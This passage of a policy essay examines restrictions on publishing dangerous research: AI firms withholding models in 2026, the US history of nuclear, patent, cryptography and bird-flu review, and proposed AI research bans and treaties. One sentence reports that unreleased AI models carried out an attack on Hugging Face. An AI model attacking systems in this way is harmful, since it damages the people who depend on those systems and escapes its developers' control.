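AI companies limited access to their models, or planned to, several times in 2026. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI planned to offer a similar model only to a small set of companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI prepared to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking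 abilities to trusted testers at first.

Selective access suits this problem fairly well because it is clear who the defenders are. Companies that maintain important software can use the model to find and fix flaws in it before attackers get similar tools. There is no such separate group of defenders for a better training method.

Grace's journal would also have trouble revoking access, because it would hold papers rather than models. A developer can shut off an API, but people who had read a paper would still remember it. The journal could avoid this problem by giving safety researchers the products of a method instead of the method itself. For example, the author could train two small models, one with the method and one without, and let researchers compare them on the author's servers. The researchers would learn something about the method's effects without learning how it works. But somebody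 would have to pay for the training, and the comparison would miss dangers that appear only in large models.

### Slowing rivals and slowing oneself

A company that stops publishing slows its rivals but not necessarily itself. Suppose Company A discovers ten improvements a year and Company B discovers eight different ones, all equally useful, and each company can use whatever the other publishes.

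| | Improvements A can use | Improvements B can use |
|---|---|---|
| Both publish | 18 | 18 |
| Only B publishes | 18 | 8 |
| Neither publishes | 10 | 8 |

When A stops publishing, B loses more than half its improvements, but A loses none and slows down only if B stops publishing too. The effect is also smaller if they keep making the same discoveries. If six of the improvements were the same, A would have 12 while B published and 10 after B stopped.

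A leading developer that keeps its research secret can widen its lead without delaying the most advanced system. Bostrom hoped a leader would use its lead to work on safety, but it could equally use the time to get further ahead. MIRI even expected secrecy to speed up its own research.

Internal compartments are more likely to slow the company that has them, as they slowed the Manhattan Project. People who want capabilities research to slow down would partly welcome that. But the compartments would also hinder the company's safety staff, and managers would presumably remove the ones that delayed products most.

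Withholding a model from customers doesn't stop its developer from using it either. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it, but that staff were using it "heavily" for coding, work by AI agents and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better than its predecessor at many of these tasks, so it may well have helped Anthropic build later models.

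OpenAI went further that month when it slowed its own work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. Anthropic had earlier promised to pause training if its controls fell behind a model's abilities, but it withdrew the promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is a reasonable worry about pausing alone, but any company that doesn't want to pause can make the same argument.

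On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

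The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how large the gap is. But some evidence of it is public, including the hundreds of mathematical proofs that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, supports this view, since unreleased models carried it out. Anthropic also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, which held back its own development. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, but as its spokesperson described them, the requirements might affect only when customers get a model.

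Some insiders favour a compromise in which the strongest models stay inside the companies and outsiders get limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. Business Today reports that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use. The products would also earn money that the companies could spend on training still stronger models.

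## State review of nuclear, cryptographic and biological papers

Unlike a company, a government can try to impose secrecy on people who have never worked for it. State review means examination by a government body with formal or informal power to stop or delay publication. Gregory Breit's committee of 1940 had no such power, and the government was not involved in it. Since 1945 the United States has reviewed work on nuclear physics, inventions, cryptography and bird flu, under different rules for each.

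### What the Army released in 1945

Before the bomb was ready, General Groves asked Henry Smyth to write an account of the project for the public. The Army released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Smyth explained fission, chain reactions and the general methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, but left out the design of the bomb. Groves warned in a foreword that anyone who disclosed or obtained further information without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

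Scientists could therefore use the Smyth Report to judge what they could disclose. They could safely repeat what it contained, but took a risk if they went further. John Tate used it this way when he released the withheld fission papers in 1946.

One book couldn't settle every case, so the government had to make finer distinctions. Manley, a Los Alamos physicist who helped run the release of documents after the war, described the process in 1950. In November 1945 Groves appointed a committee of seven scientists, chaired by Richard Tolman, to decide what the project could publish. They reported in 15 days. They doubted that hiding science could make the country safer in the long run. They wrote that close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but that it would weaken the United States disastrously in perhaps twenty.

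The committee sorted information into three classes:

- Class I was basic science with little direct bearing on bombs or the materials for them, and the committee wanted it released at once. It included medical research, the elementary theory of reactors and the chemistry of fluorine, which industry needed.
- Class II was useful to science but also bore directly on weapons or production, such as the nuclear properties of certain isotopes. Its release would depend on how international relations developed.
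- Class III was mostly of military use, such as bomb designs and the size of the stockpile. It would stay secret until the threat of atomic war had really diminished.

The director of the author's laboratory first checked a paper against a guide. A scientist from one of the project's main laboratories then reviewed it in detail, and a central office made the decision. Technical papers seem to have moved through this process fairly predictably. General articles about atomic policy were much harder to get through review. Manley describes an imaginary one that is sent to ten offices and divisions of the Atomic Energy Commission, then to the commissioners, several committees, the Defense and State Departments and finally, if it gets that far, the President.

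### Secret from birth

Congress set a stricter rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge. The Act classed as Restricted Data all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the Commission chose to release.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist works it out without government help. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes such data as in effect "born classified". Most other government secrets became secret only when an official classified them.

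Taken literally, this would have covered much of ordinary physics. In January 1946 Tolman's committee had recommended that the project declassify whole fields at once, but Manley says that a "panicky attitude" to anything atomic got in the way. The Commission didn't officially recognise open areas of research until September 1948. It then let laboratory directors release papers in those areas themselves. In 1949 the Commission's system declassified 1,250 papers, 60% of them without going through the central office.

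In 1954 Congress replaced the Act, mainly so that private companies could build reactors, but it kept the Restricted Data category. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that it is a crime to communicate such data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law, which allows the government to block an article before it appears.

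### The Progressive case

The government used that power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, over an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had based the article on public sources and interviews with scientists and staff at the Department of Energy, which had by then taken over the Commission's weapons work.

The Department conceded that much of the science was public but argued that the danger lay in certain concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. Manley had come across the same argument thirty years earlier, when officials worried that a collection of harmless papers might be harmful. He pointed out that a reasonably active rival could collect the papers himself.

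With some misgivings, Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March 1979. He thought that wrongly delaying an article would do less damage than wrongly allowing one that helped another country build a hydrogen bomb.

Six months later, on 16 September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter to a senator in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, gave his own account of the bomb. The government then asked for the injunction to be lifted, since there was little left to protect, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No appeal court decided whether the government can lawfully use the born-secret rule to stop a private writer from publishing.

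The lawsuit probably did some harm to secrecy. In 1950 the Commission would not comment on articles by people without access to secrets, because a comment might confirm a guess. By going to court over Morland's article, the Department revealed that he had got something important right. It also made the design of the hydrogen bomb a national news story, which probably encouraged people like Hansen.

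### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 deals with patents, which are a form of publication because an inventor has to explain how the invention works in order to get one. If the head of a defence agency thinks that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep silent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. (An inventor can claim compensation, though few have done so.)

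The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) sharply criticizes the handling of secrecy orders. The Patent Office could do little to resist an order except point out that the invention had already been published. Agency heads had delegated their authority to officials far below them, and no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified.

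The committee's example of ship paint shows why an agency might hide a description of something it uses openly. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that he could hand anyone a barrel of the Navy's barnacle-resistant paint and defy them to work out how to make it within a reasonable time. He said a patent application for the same paint would have deserved a secrecy order because it "tells the complete story". The committee was not convinced that agencies applied this reasoning consistently, since the Navy later patented a better paint without secrecy and advertised it for licensing.

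Secrecy orders can also outlast their purpose. The Air Force declassified some radar-absorbing tiles in September 1970, but the order on the patent application stayed in force until February 1975.

Patent Office figures reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024.

| Fiscal year | Orders in force at the end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
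|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Private inventors thus received about 11% of the new orders over the five years and none in the last. The Patent Office doesn't publish this breakdown for all orders in force. The yearly share varies widely, and in 2018 it was about half (43 of 85), according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). *Your patent sucks*, an online video, gives higher figures for fiscal 2025 (6,543 orders in force and 18 new ones on private inventors), but it is a weaker source than the Patent Office.

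Most of the other orders fall on the government's own employees and contractors, who generally know that their work is sensitive. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) remarks that in these cases the government is silencing itself. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, is more worried about private inventors, who may have had no warning that their invention was dangerous. An inventor can avoid an order by never applying for a patent.

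### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

In October 1977, George Davida's university in Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later, the Patent Office ordered him not to explain its principles to anyone but federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases made the news, and the government withdrew the orders before the end of 1978.

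Until 1976, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had a near-monopoly on cryptography. That year, Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which Britain's GCHQ had kept secret. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but the NSA still regarded the technique as classified.

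In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that published Hellman's work. He warned that papers at a coming symposium might break arms export rules, which covered technical data about encryption as well as machines. Presenting a paper to an audience that included foreigners could count as export. Meyer gave only his home address, and the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, later denied that the agency was behind the letter.

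Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer for advice. The lawyer thought publishing was legal and said the university would defend him, but warned that he could still go to jail if convicted. The symposium went ahead that October, and nobody was prosecuted. Hellman presented his students' papers for them because they had more to lose from a long court case.

The export rules were a weak legal basis for censorship. In 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that using them to stop private scientists from publishing on cryptography was unconstitutional. Such use amounts to a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before it takes place, which American courts rarely permit. But the advice wasn't binding, and the NSA went on arguing that the rules applied (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). Inman also sought a law modelled on the Atomic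 Energy Act. His bill was "dead on arrival", according to the NSA history, because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and President Carter wanted to protect academic freedom.

The NSA had more success with research grants. The National Science Foundation, a large government funder of basic science, agreed in 1977 to send it proposals on cryptography for comment. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, and offered to discuss funding the work instead. The Foundation funded both, but it made Adleman agree that if a result might need classifying, he would hold it back for up to 60 days while officials looked at it. But the NSA had earlier approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because, according to the agency's history, his proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

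### The voluntary review of 1981

Inman then tried persuasion. At his request, the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the group considered making review compulsory but rejected the idea. Its members had no security clearances, so they couldn't judge how much secrecy the NSA needed, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

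Under the plan they recommended in 1981, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Nobody had to submit a paper or accept the outcome. Davida, the only dissenting member, feared that a voluntary system would be the first step towards a compulsory one. His fear was reasonable. According to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982), by April 1982 Inman, who had moved to the CIA, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't volunteer it.

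By the time Wallerstein wrote, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and in both cases everyone involved was satisfied with the solution.

Accounts differ on how well the scheme worked after that. Pierce repeats a claim that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. This looks exaggerated, because 46 was a substantial share for a field that produced fewer than 100 papers a year. MIT routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography papers, which may have helped. In 1996 the National Research Council described the procedure as still in effect and said that the NSA had asked for few changes. Inman, however, told Corrigan-Gibbs that it lasted about a decade and then "fell apart". Perhaps authors gradually stopped using the procedure, though nobody abolished it.

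Inman blamed the rapid growth in uses for cryptography. Banks and other businesses needed to protect their computers, so more people worked on encryption, many of whom did not know about the agreement. The NSA had also worried from the start that one "blockbuster" paper could slip through, because authors sent manuscripts to the agency and the journal at the same time.

With hindsight Inman thought he had overestimated the danger. Foreign governments took up the new methods more slowly than he had expected, and the theft of American military designs later convinced him that weak encryption at home was a serious problem. He said that if he were deciding again, he would want to know how quickly the researchers could make their systems available.

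### Directive 189

The export rules still worried scientists in other fields. In August 1982, according to Pierce, federal departments threatened to enforce them and forced organisers to remove more than 100 unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that year that security through secrecy would slow American science and ultimately weaken the country.

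President Reagan broadly accepted this view in September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189. It applies to federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. If national security requires controls on the results, agencies must classify them, and they are supposed to consider whether to do so before awarding the money. They may not restrict the publication of unclassified work unless a statute lets them.

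The government must therefore either classify a project and accept the trouble of guarding it, or leave the researchers free to publish. The directive is meant to prevent a vague middle category of unclassified work that officials still don't want people to read.

Directive 189 doesn't cover research that companies pay for, and because it makes an exception for statutes, the laws on Restricted Data and exports still apply. It is a presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it without asking Congress, though none appears to have done so. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in force, and in 2010 the Defense Department told its research managers to follow it.

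### Bernstein's code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export rules on cryptography in court. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining the idea. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials said he did because Snuffle counted as a munition.

He sued in 1995. The government later conceded that he could publish the paper, but it still required a license for the source code, the version of a program that people write and read. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government then moved encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and she ruled against those too.

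A panel of three appeal judges agreed with her in May 1999, by two votes to one. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules on publishing source code before the rehearing could take place. A judge dismissed what was left of the lawsuit in 2003, after the government said it did not intend to enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein. As with *The Progressive*, the dispute ended before a higher court settled it. By then anyone could download strong encryption, so a government victory would have come too late to achieve much.

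### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu kills a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In 2011 two teams produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

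The NIH sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods that would let somebody repeat the work. This was the board's first such recommendation, and it was not binding. The editors were willing to delay publication. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, wanted the government to plan how to give the omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

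Nobody set up a system for limiting access to the two flu papers in time. Flu experts and officials met at the World Health Organization in Geneva in February 2012 and concluded that creating one would be too slow and difficult. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a further delay. Health authorities in many countries wanted to look for the mutations described in the papers in local birds, so many people had a good reason to read them.

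In late March the board reconsidered, using revised versions of the papers. Fouchier had also made clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. If it had still opposed full publication, it would probably have had to rely on the editors' willingness to keep waiting.

The Dutch government also told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, under European rules on goods and information with both civilian and military uses. These rules exempt basic scientific research, but the government did not think that making a flu virus airborne qualified. Fouchier first said he would publish anyway, then applied under protest and got his licence in April 2012. A Dutch court held in 2013 that he had needed it. An appeal court set that ruling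 aside in 2015 because the licence had already been granted, and did not decide whether he had needed one.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### From papers to experiments

American policy has since focused on research before it is ready to publish. In March 2012 the government told agencies to screen the research they fund on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a disease spread more easily. An agency could agree with the researchers in advance on how to communicate the results. If that wasn't enough, it could ask them to remove details voluntarily, or it could classify the work or stop funding it. This follows Directive 189, since classification is the only one of these measures that prevents publication without the researchers' consent.

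In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make the flu virus or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system of review was ready. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order restricting federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. It told agencies to stop funding this research in countries such as China and Iran, and to suspend funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose access to federal life-science grants for up to five years. The NIH asked its grant holders that summer to identify projects that might be affected. The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to replace the 2024 policy,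 but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without a replacement.

The order controls experiments and funding, and places few limits on what scientists may publish. This makes sense if the government learned from 2012 that restricting a finished paper comes late, because its authors, referees and editors already know what is in it. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, about three months before the board made its first recommendation. Stopping an experiment is a blunter method than restricting publication, because any benefit the result would have had is lost.

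### When review was workable

Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography in 1982 for reasons that applied to few other fields. A few dozen researchers did nearly all the work, and most of them knew each other. The NSA understood their papers because it used cryptography itself, and few of the papers posed a problem.

Restricting publication requires every author to cooperate, which is easier in a small field. Nuclear weapons research was even easier to control, since hardly anyone could experiment with plutonium unless the government supplied it. But Morland didn't need plutonium, because government scientists had done the experiments decades earlier and he only had to work out what they had found.

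State funding gives officials some influence over authors before the work starts, when a researcher can still turn down the terms. Officials had no such influence over Hansen, who worked independently. This influence also depends on somebody recognising danger in a proposal, which the NSA failed to do with Rivest's.

Authors also need to recognise the danger. Pierce notes that American journalists complied well with voluntary censorship in the Second World War, when officials gave them a narrow list of military facts to avoid. They had complied less reliably in the First World War, and businesses largely ignored a voluntary 1954 scheme to withhold unclassified "strategic" data. But a useful list reveals sensitive information, as Manley admitted. The Atomic Energy Commission's guide to what it could release was secret, and so was the Patent Office's list of which inventions to refer to the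 military. When Hellman offered to avoid sensitive topics, the NSA's staff wouldn't tell him which topics those were.

Editors can make review work without any law, as they did in 1940, or defeat it, as the IEEE did in 1977 by going ahead with its symposium. They are most likely to agree to it when they believe the people who need a result will still get it.

The bird flu papers met nearly all these conditions. They came from two laboratories with one main funder, the danger was easy to understand, and two editors were willing to wait. The board still held the papers back for only about six months, because health officials around the world needed the details and no government had a way to share them with those officials alone.

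## State control of AI research results

No American law requires the author of an AI paper to show it to officials before publishing it. The government can influence which models companies release and who may buy advanced chips, and it can set conditions on research it funds. It has much less power over research that companies and universities fund themselves.

### Export rules and published papers

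The Commerce Department's export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California counts as exporting it to that colleague's country.

The rules exclude published information, meaning anything the public can get without restriction, for example from a website or at an open conference. They also exclude manuscripts sent to co-authors, editors and referees, as long as the author intends them to become public. They treat fundamental research similarly if the researchers haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

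This is a problem for a journal like Grace's, because an author who has agreed to an indefinite seal might lose both exclusions. Few AI methods are on the list of controlled technologies, so for now this would seldom matter. But if the government put a dangerous training method on the list, its author might need a licence to send it in confidence to a referee in Singapore, even though they could probably still post it publicly online.

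In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The rule exempted published weights and didn't cover papers. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

According to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the government has since acted more directly against a company, imposing export controls on a leading AI developer in 2026 "with little to no justification". Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on AI, said the government would probably do so again to a company that didn't "cooperate". Cato is a libertarian think tank and tends to be suspicious of such powers, but Michael's threat is on record.

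Companies also comply with informal requests. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July 2026. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an administration framework, still unpublished in mid-October, as a de facto licensing system for models. These measures concern models rather than papers, but a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release might hold back a paper if they asked, and outsiders might never find out.

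### Could the government classify private research?

The executive order that governs most classified information allows officials to classify only what the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. A training method that a company develops with its own money normally meets none of these conditions. The government could impose a secrecy order on it only if the company applied for a patent.

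Restricted Data is the main exception, because private people can create it. Zhang and Henderson argue that AI models might create it too. If a model explained how to build a nuclear bomb, its answer could be Restricted Data even if the model had pieced it together from public sources. Safeguards on open weights are easy to remove, so the weights might be Restricted Data as soon as training put the information into them. For a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. A prosecutor could also use a developer's published warnings about nuclear risks to argue that the developer had reason to expect harm.

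Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers at what point a model would raise these questions and how to test for it. Their argument covers only nuclear information, though. A paper on cheaper training contains none, so Congress would have to pass a new law to make it secret from the moment it is written.

Such a law would face challenges under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Judge Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article in *The Progressive* met this standard. The government would find it much harder to show such damage from a training method, because the damage depends on somebody else using the method to build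 a powerful system and then misusing or losing control of it. The government would have a stronger case if it paid for the research and made secrecy a condition of the contract.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act mostly requires developers to disclose more. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation, including how they trained the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The office has to protect trade secrets, so it can see details that companies keep from the public. The Act exempts models developed only for scientific research, and it gives nobody the power to block a paper's publication. Export rules might still restrict publication, as Fouchier's dispute with the Dutch government showed.

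China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public but not to research that a company or university keeps to itself. Since 2020, China has also required licences to export certain AI technologies, such as systems that recommend content to individual users. Its state secrets law could cover much more, because officials have wide discretion over what counts as a secret.

Chinese authorities have reportedly restricted researchers' travel as well. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly because the travelers might reveal confidential information. Those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans beforehand and say whom they had met when they returned. Soon afterwards The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees'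 passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Yet in January 2025 DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a paper on its method. If the reports are right, the authorities worried more about what researchers might say abroad than about what they published.

### Proposals for stronger control

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team proposed a much stricter system in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement, led by the United States and China, would postpone AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task until somebody knows how to make it safe, which could take decades. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. It acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for this.

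Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a similar proposal in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want to make it illegal to publish research into more powerful and efficient AI techniques. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, puts this proposal into legal language.

Other people want the state to run AI development itself. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in general. A 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis would instead create an international consortium with the sole right to develop advanced AI.

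| | MIRI's draft agreement | Treaty on the book's website | National state-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Methods that greatly improve general-purpose AI or cut its computing needs, training that escapes monitoring, and better AI chips | Any improvement to the methods behind leading models, training on scattered or consumer hardware, AI other than machine learning, and better AI chips | Work the state pays for |
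| Who decides | A research division with a member from each country, under a council led by the United States and China | A similar division, under a council of 15 countries | Government classification officials |
| How breaches come to light | Interviews, employment checks, auditors, whistleblowers and inspections | The same, plus checks on researchers' whereabouts | Vetting and monitoring of staff |
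| Penalty for individuals | Set by each country, possibly severe | Set by each country | Loss of clearance or prosecution |
| Penalty for states | Sanctions, loss of chips and, in the last resort, action to disrupt the work | The same, including military action against AI hardware | None |

Both treaties would divide restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring. Countries would have to prevent banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. MIRI's team suggests that a government could begin by restricting publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. For penalties, it points to the fines and prison terms in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, it suggests that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against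 humanity.

MIRI's team says its ban would be narrow and would leave researchers free to work on specific applications, such as drug discovery. The treaty on the book's website is broader, restricting any improvement that makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. That would cover a large part of what machine-learning conferences publish. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's agency could also widen the restrictions immediately for 30 days, before the council voted.

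Under MIRI's draft, a researcher who accidentally discovered a banned result would report it through a secure national channel, and the report would go to the international research division. The draft also requires the agreement's technical body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. The two countries with the largest AI industries would therefore learn about dangerous discoveries they had promised not to use. If the agreement collapsed, both would already have a collection of banned results to draw on.

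A national project would avoid much of the legal difficulty, since the government can classify work done for it. But the commission wanted its project to win a race, so secrecy would slow other countries more than the project. The project would also need extraordinary security. AI Frontiers describes foreign intelligence services with more than 1,000 staff, who might recruit insiders, tamper with equipment before delivery or study a building's power use for clues about the model inside. Background checks on the project's own staff can take months or years. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly still far from this standard. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, citing the Financial Times, puts them at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels in December 2026.

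### Objections to the research bans

Governments could abuse these powers. MIRI's team admits that tracking researchers and centralising computing could help an authoritarian government, but replies that the present course is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but weaker if superintelligence is decades away, because governments would have had the power to question scientists about their work all that time. To guard against abuse, the team suggests keeping the legal powers narrow and being open about how they are used.

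Cato objects that the executive branch can already punish AI companies without clear rules or a duty to publish its reasons, and could use this power against a company whose models it considers "too woke". Cato argues that the First Amendment should limit what officials can do, because developing and using AI involves many kinds of expression. To meet this objection, a law on research would need published criteria and a right to appeal to a court. Even then, a judge would have trouble explaining a decision about a secret method.

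A government may also withhold results that the public needs. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the small federal centre that tests AI models stopped publishing its research in 2026, and officials there were asked to report informally to the White House. Critics worry that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Nobody has shown that it did, but publication controls should not restrict findings about how safely models behave.

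Safety research could also suffer because neither treaty's article on restricted research makes a separate exception for it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models both safer and more useful, so the research division could have banned it. The division's members would probably face more blame for permitting a dangerous method than for blocking a helpful one.

Other critics think a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do much of the safety research. MIRI's team answers that early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem, and that nobody knows how to make sure more capable ones can be trusted with it. If the critics are right, a ban lasting decades would prevent a lot of useful research for little benefit.

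Zhang and Henderson suggest that if ordinary people can use AI to work out nuclear secrets from public sources, governments should perhaps concentrate on what people do with the information rather than on controlling the information itself. For nuclear weapons this means guarding plutonium and enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably computing power.

### Why an idea is hard to detect

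A country with a paper on how to build a nuclear bomb still needs uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce bomb material are large and expensive. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. An inspector can put a seal on a container of uranium and later see whether anyone has opened it.

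A researcher can describe a new training method in a short message and test a small version on ordinary hardware, without any rare material. MIRI's team expects intelligence services to notice a large secret project with many researchers and chips, but admits that a few people could work on a new kind of AI with commonly available equipment.

The team therefore wants to monitor people with AI expertise. It puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and thinks that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. Governments could plausibly interview all of them. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Interviews would also be unreliable, since a researcher can lie about an idea that exists only in her head. Whistleblowers may be more useful, because a secret project needs people who understand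 the work, and some of them may be frightened by it. Both treaties would offer them asylum.

Automated research would make this harder still. When MIRI's team wrote the draft, it thought that existing models could not yet contribute much to building superintelligence. By July 2026, however, leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the employees' letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company that automated its research could use copies of a model in place of some of the people whom inspectors interview. Inspectors would then have to check what the company's computers were working on, which MIRI's team considers much harder than checking whether the computers are training a new model.

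### What control of computing clusters adds

Large training runs are easier to find than ideas because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. MIRI's draft would ban runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require approval for those above $10^{22}$. DeepSeek's R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$, would be over the limit. The draft would also require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to keep it in a monitored facility.

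These controls would also help to enforce the research ban. Developers could use only approved methods in a monitored run, and an unfamiliar method in their code would be evidence of banned research. People could still share a forbidden idea in private, but they would find it hard to use at scale.

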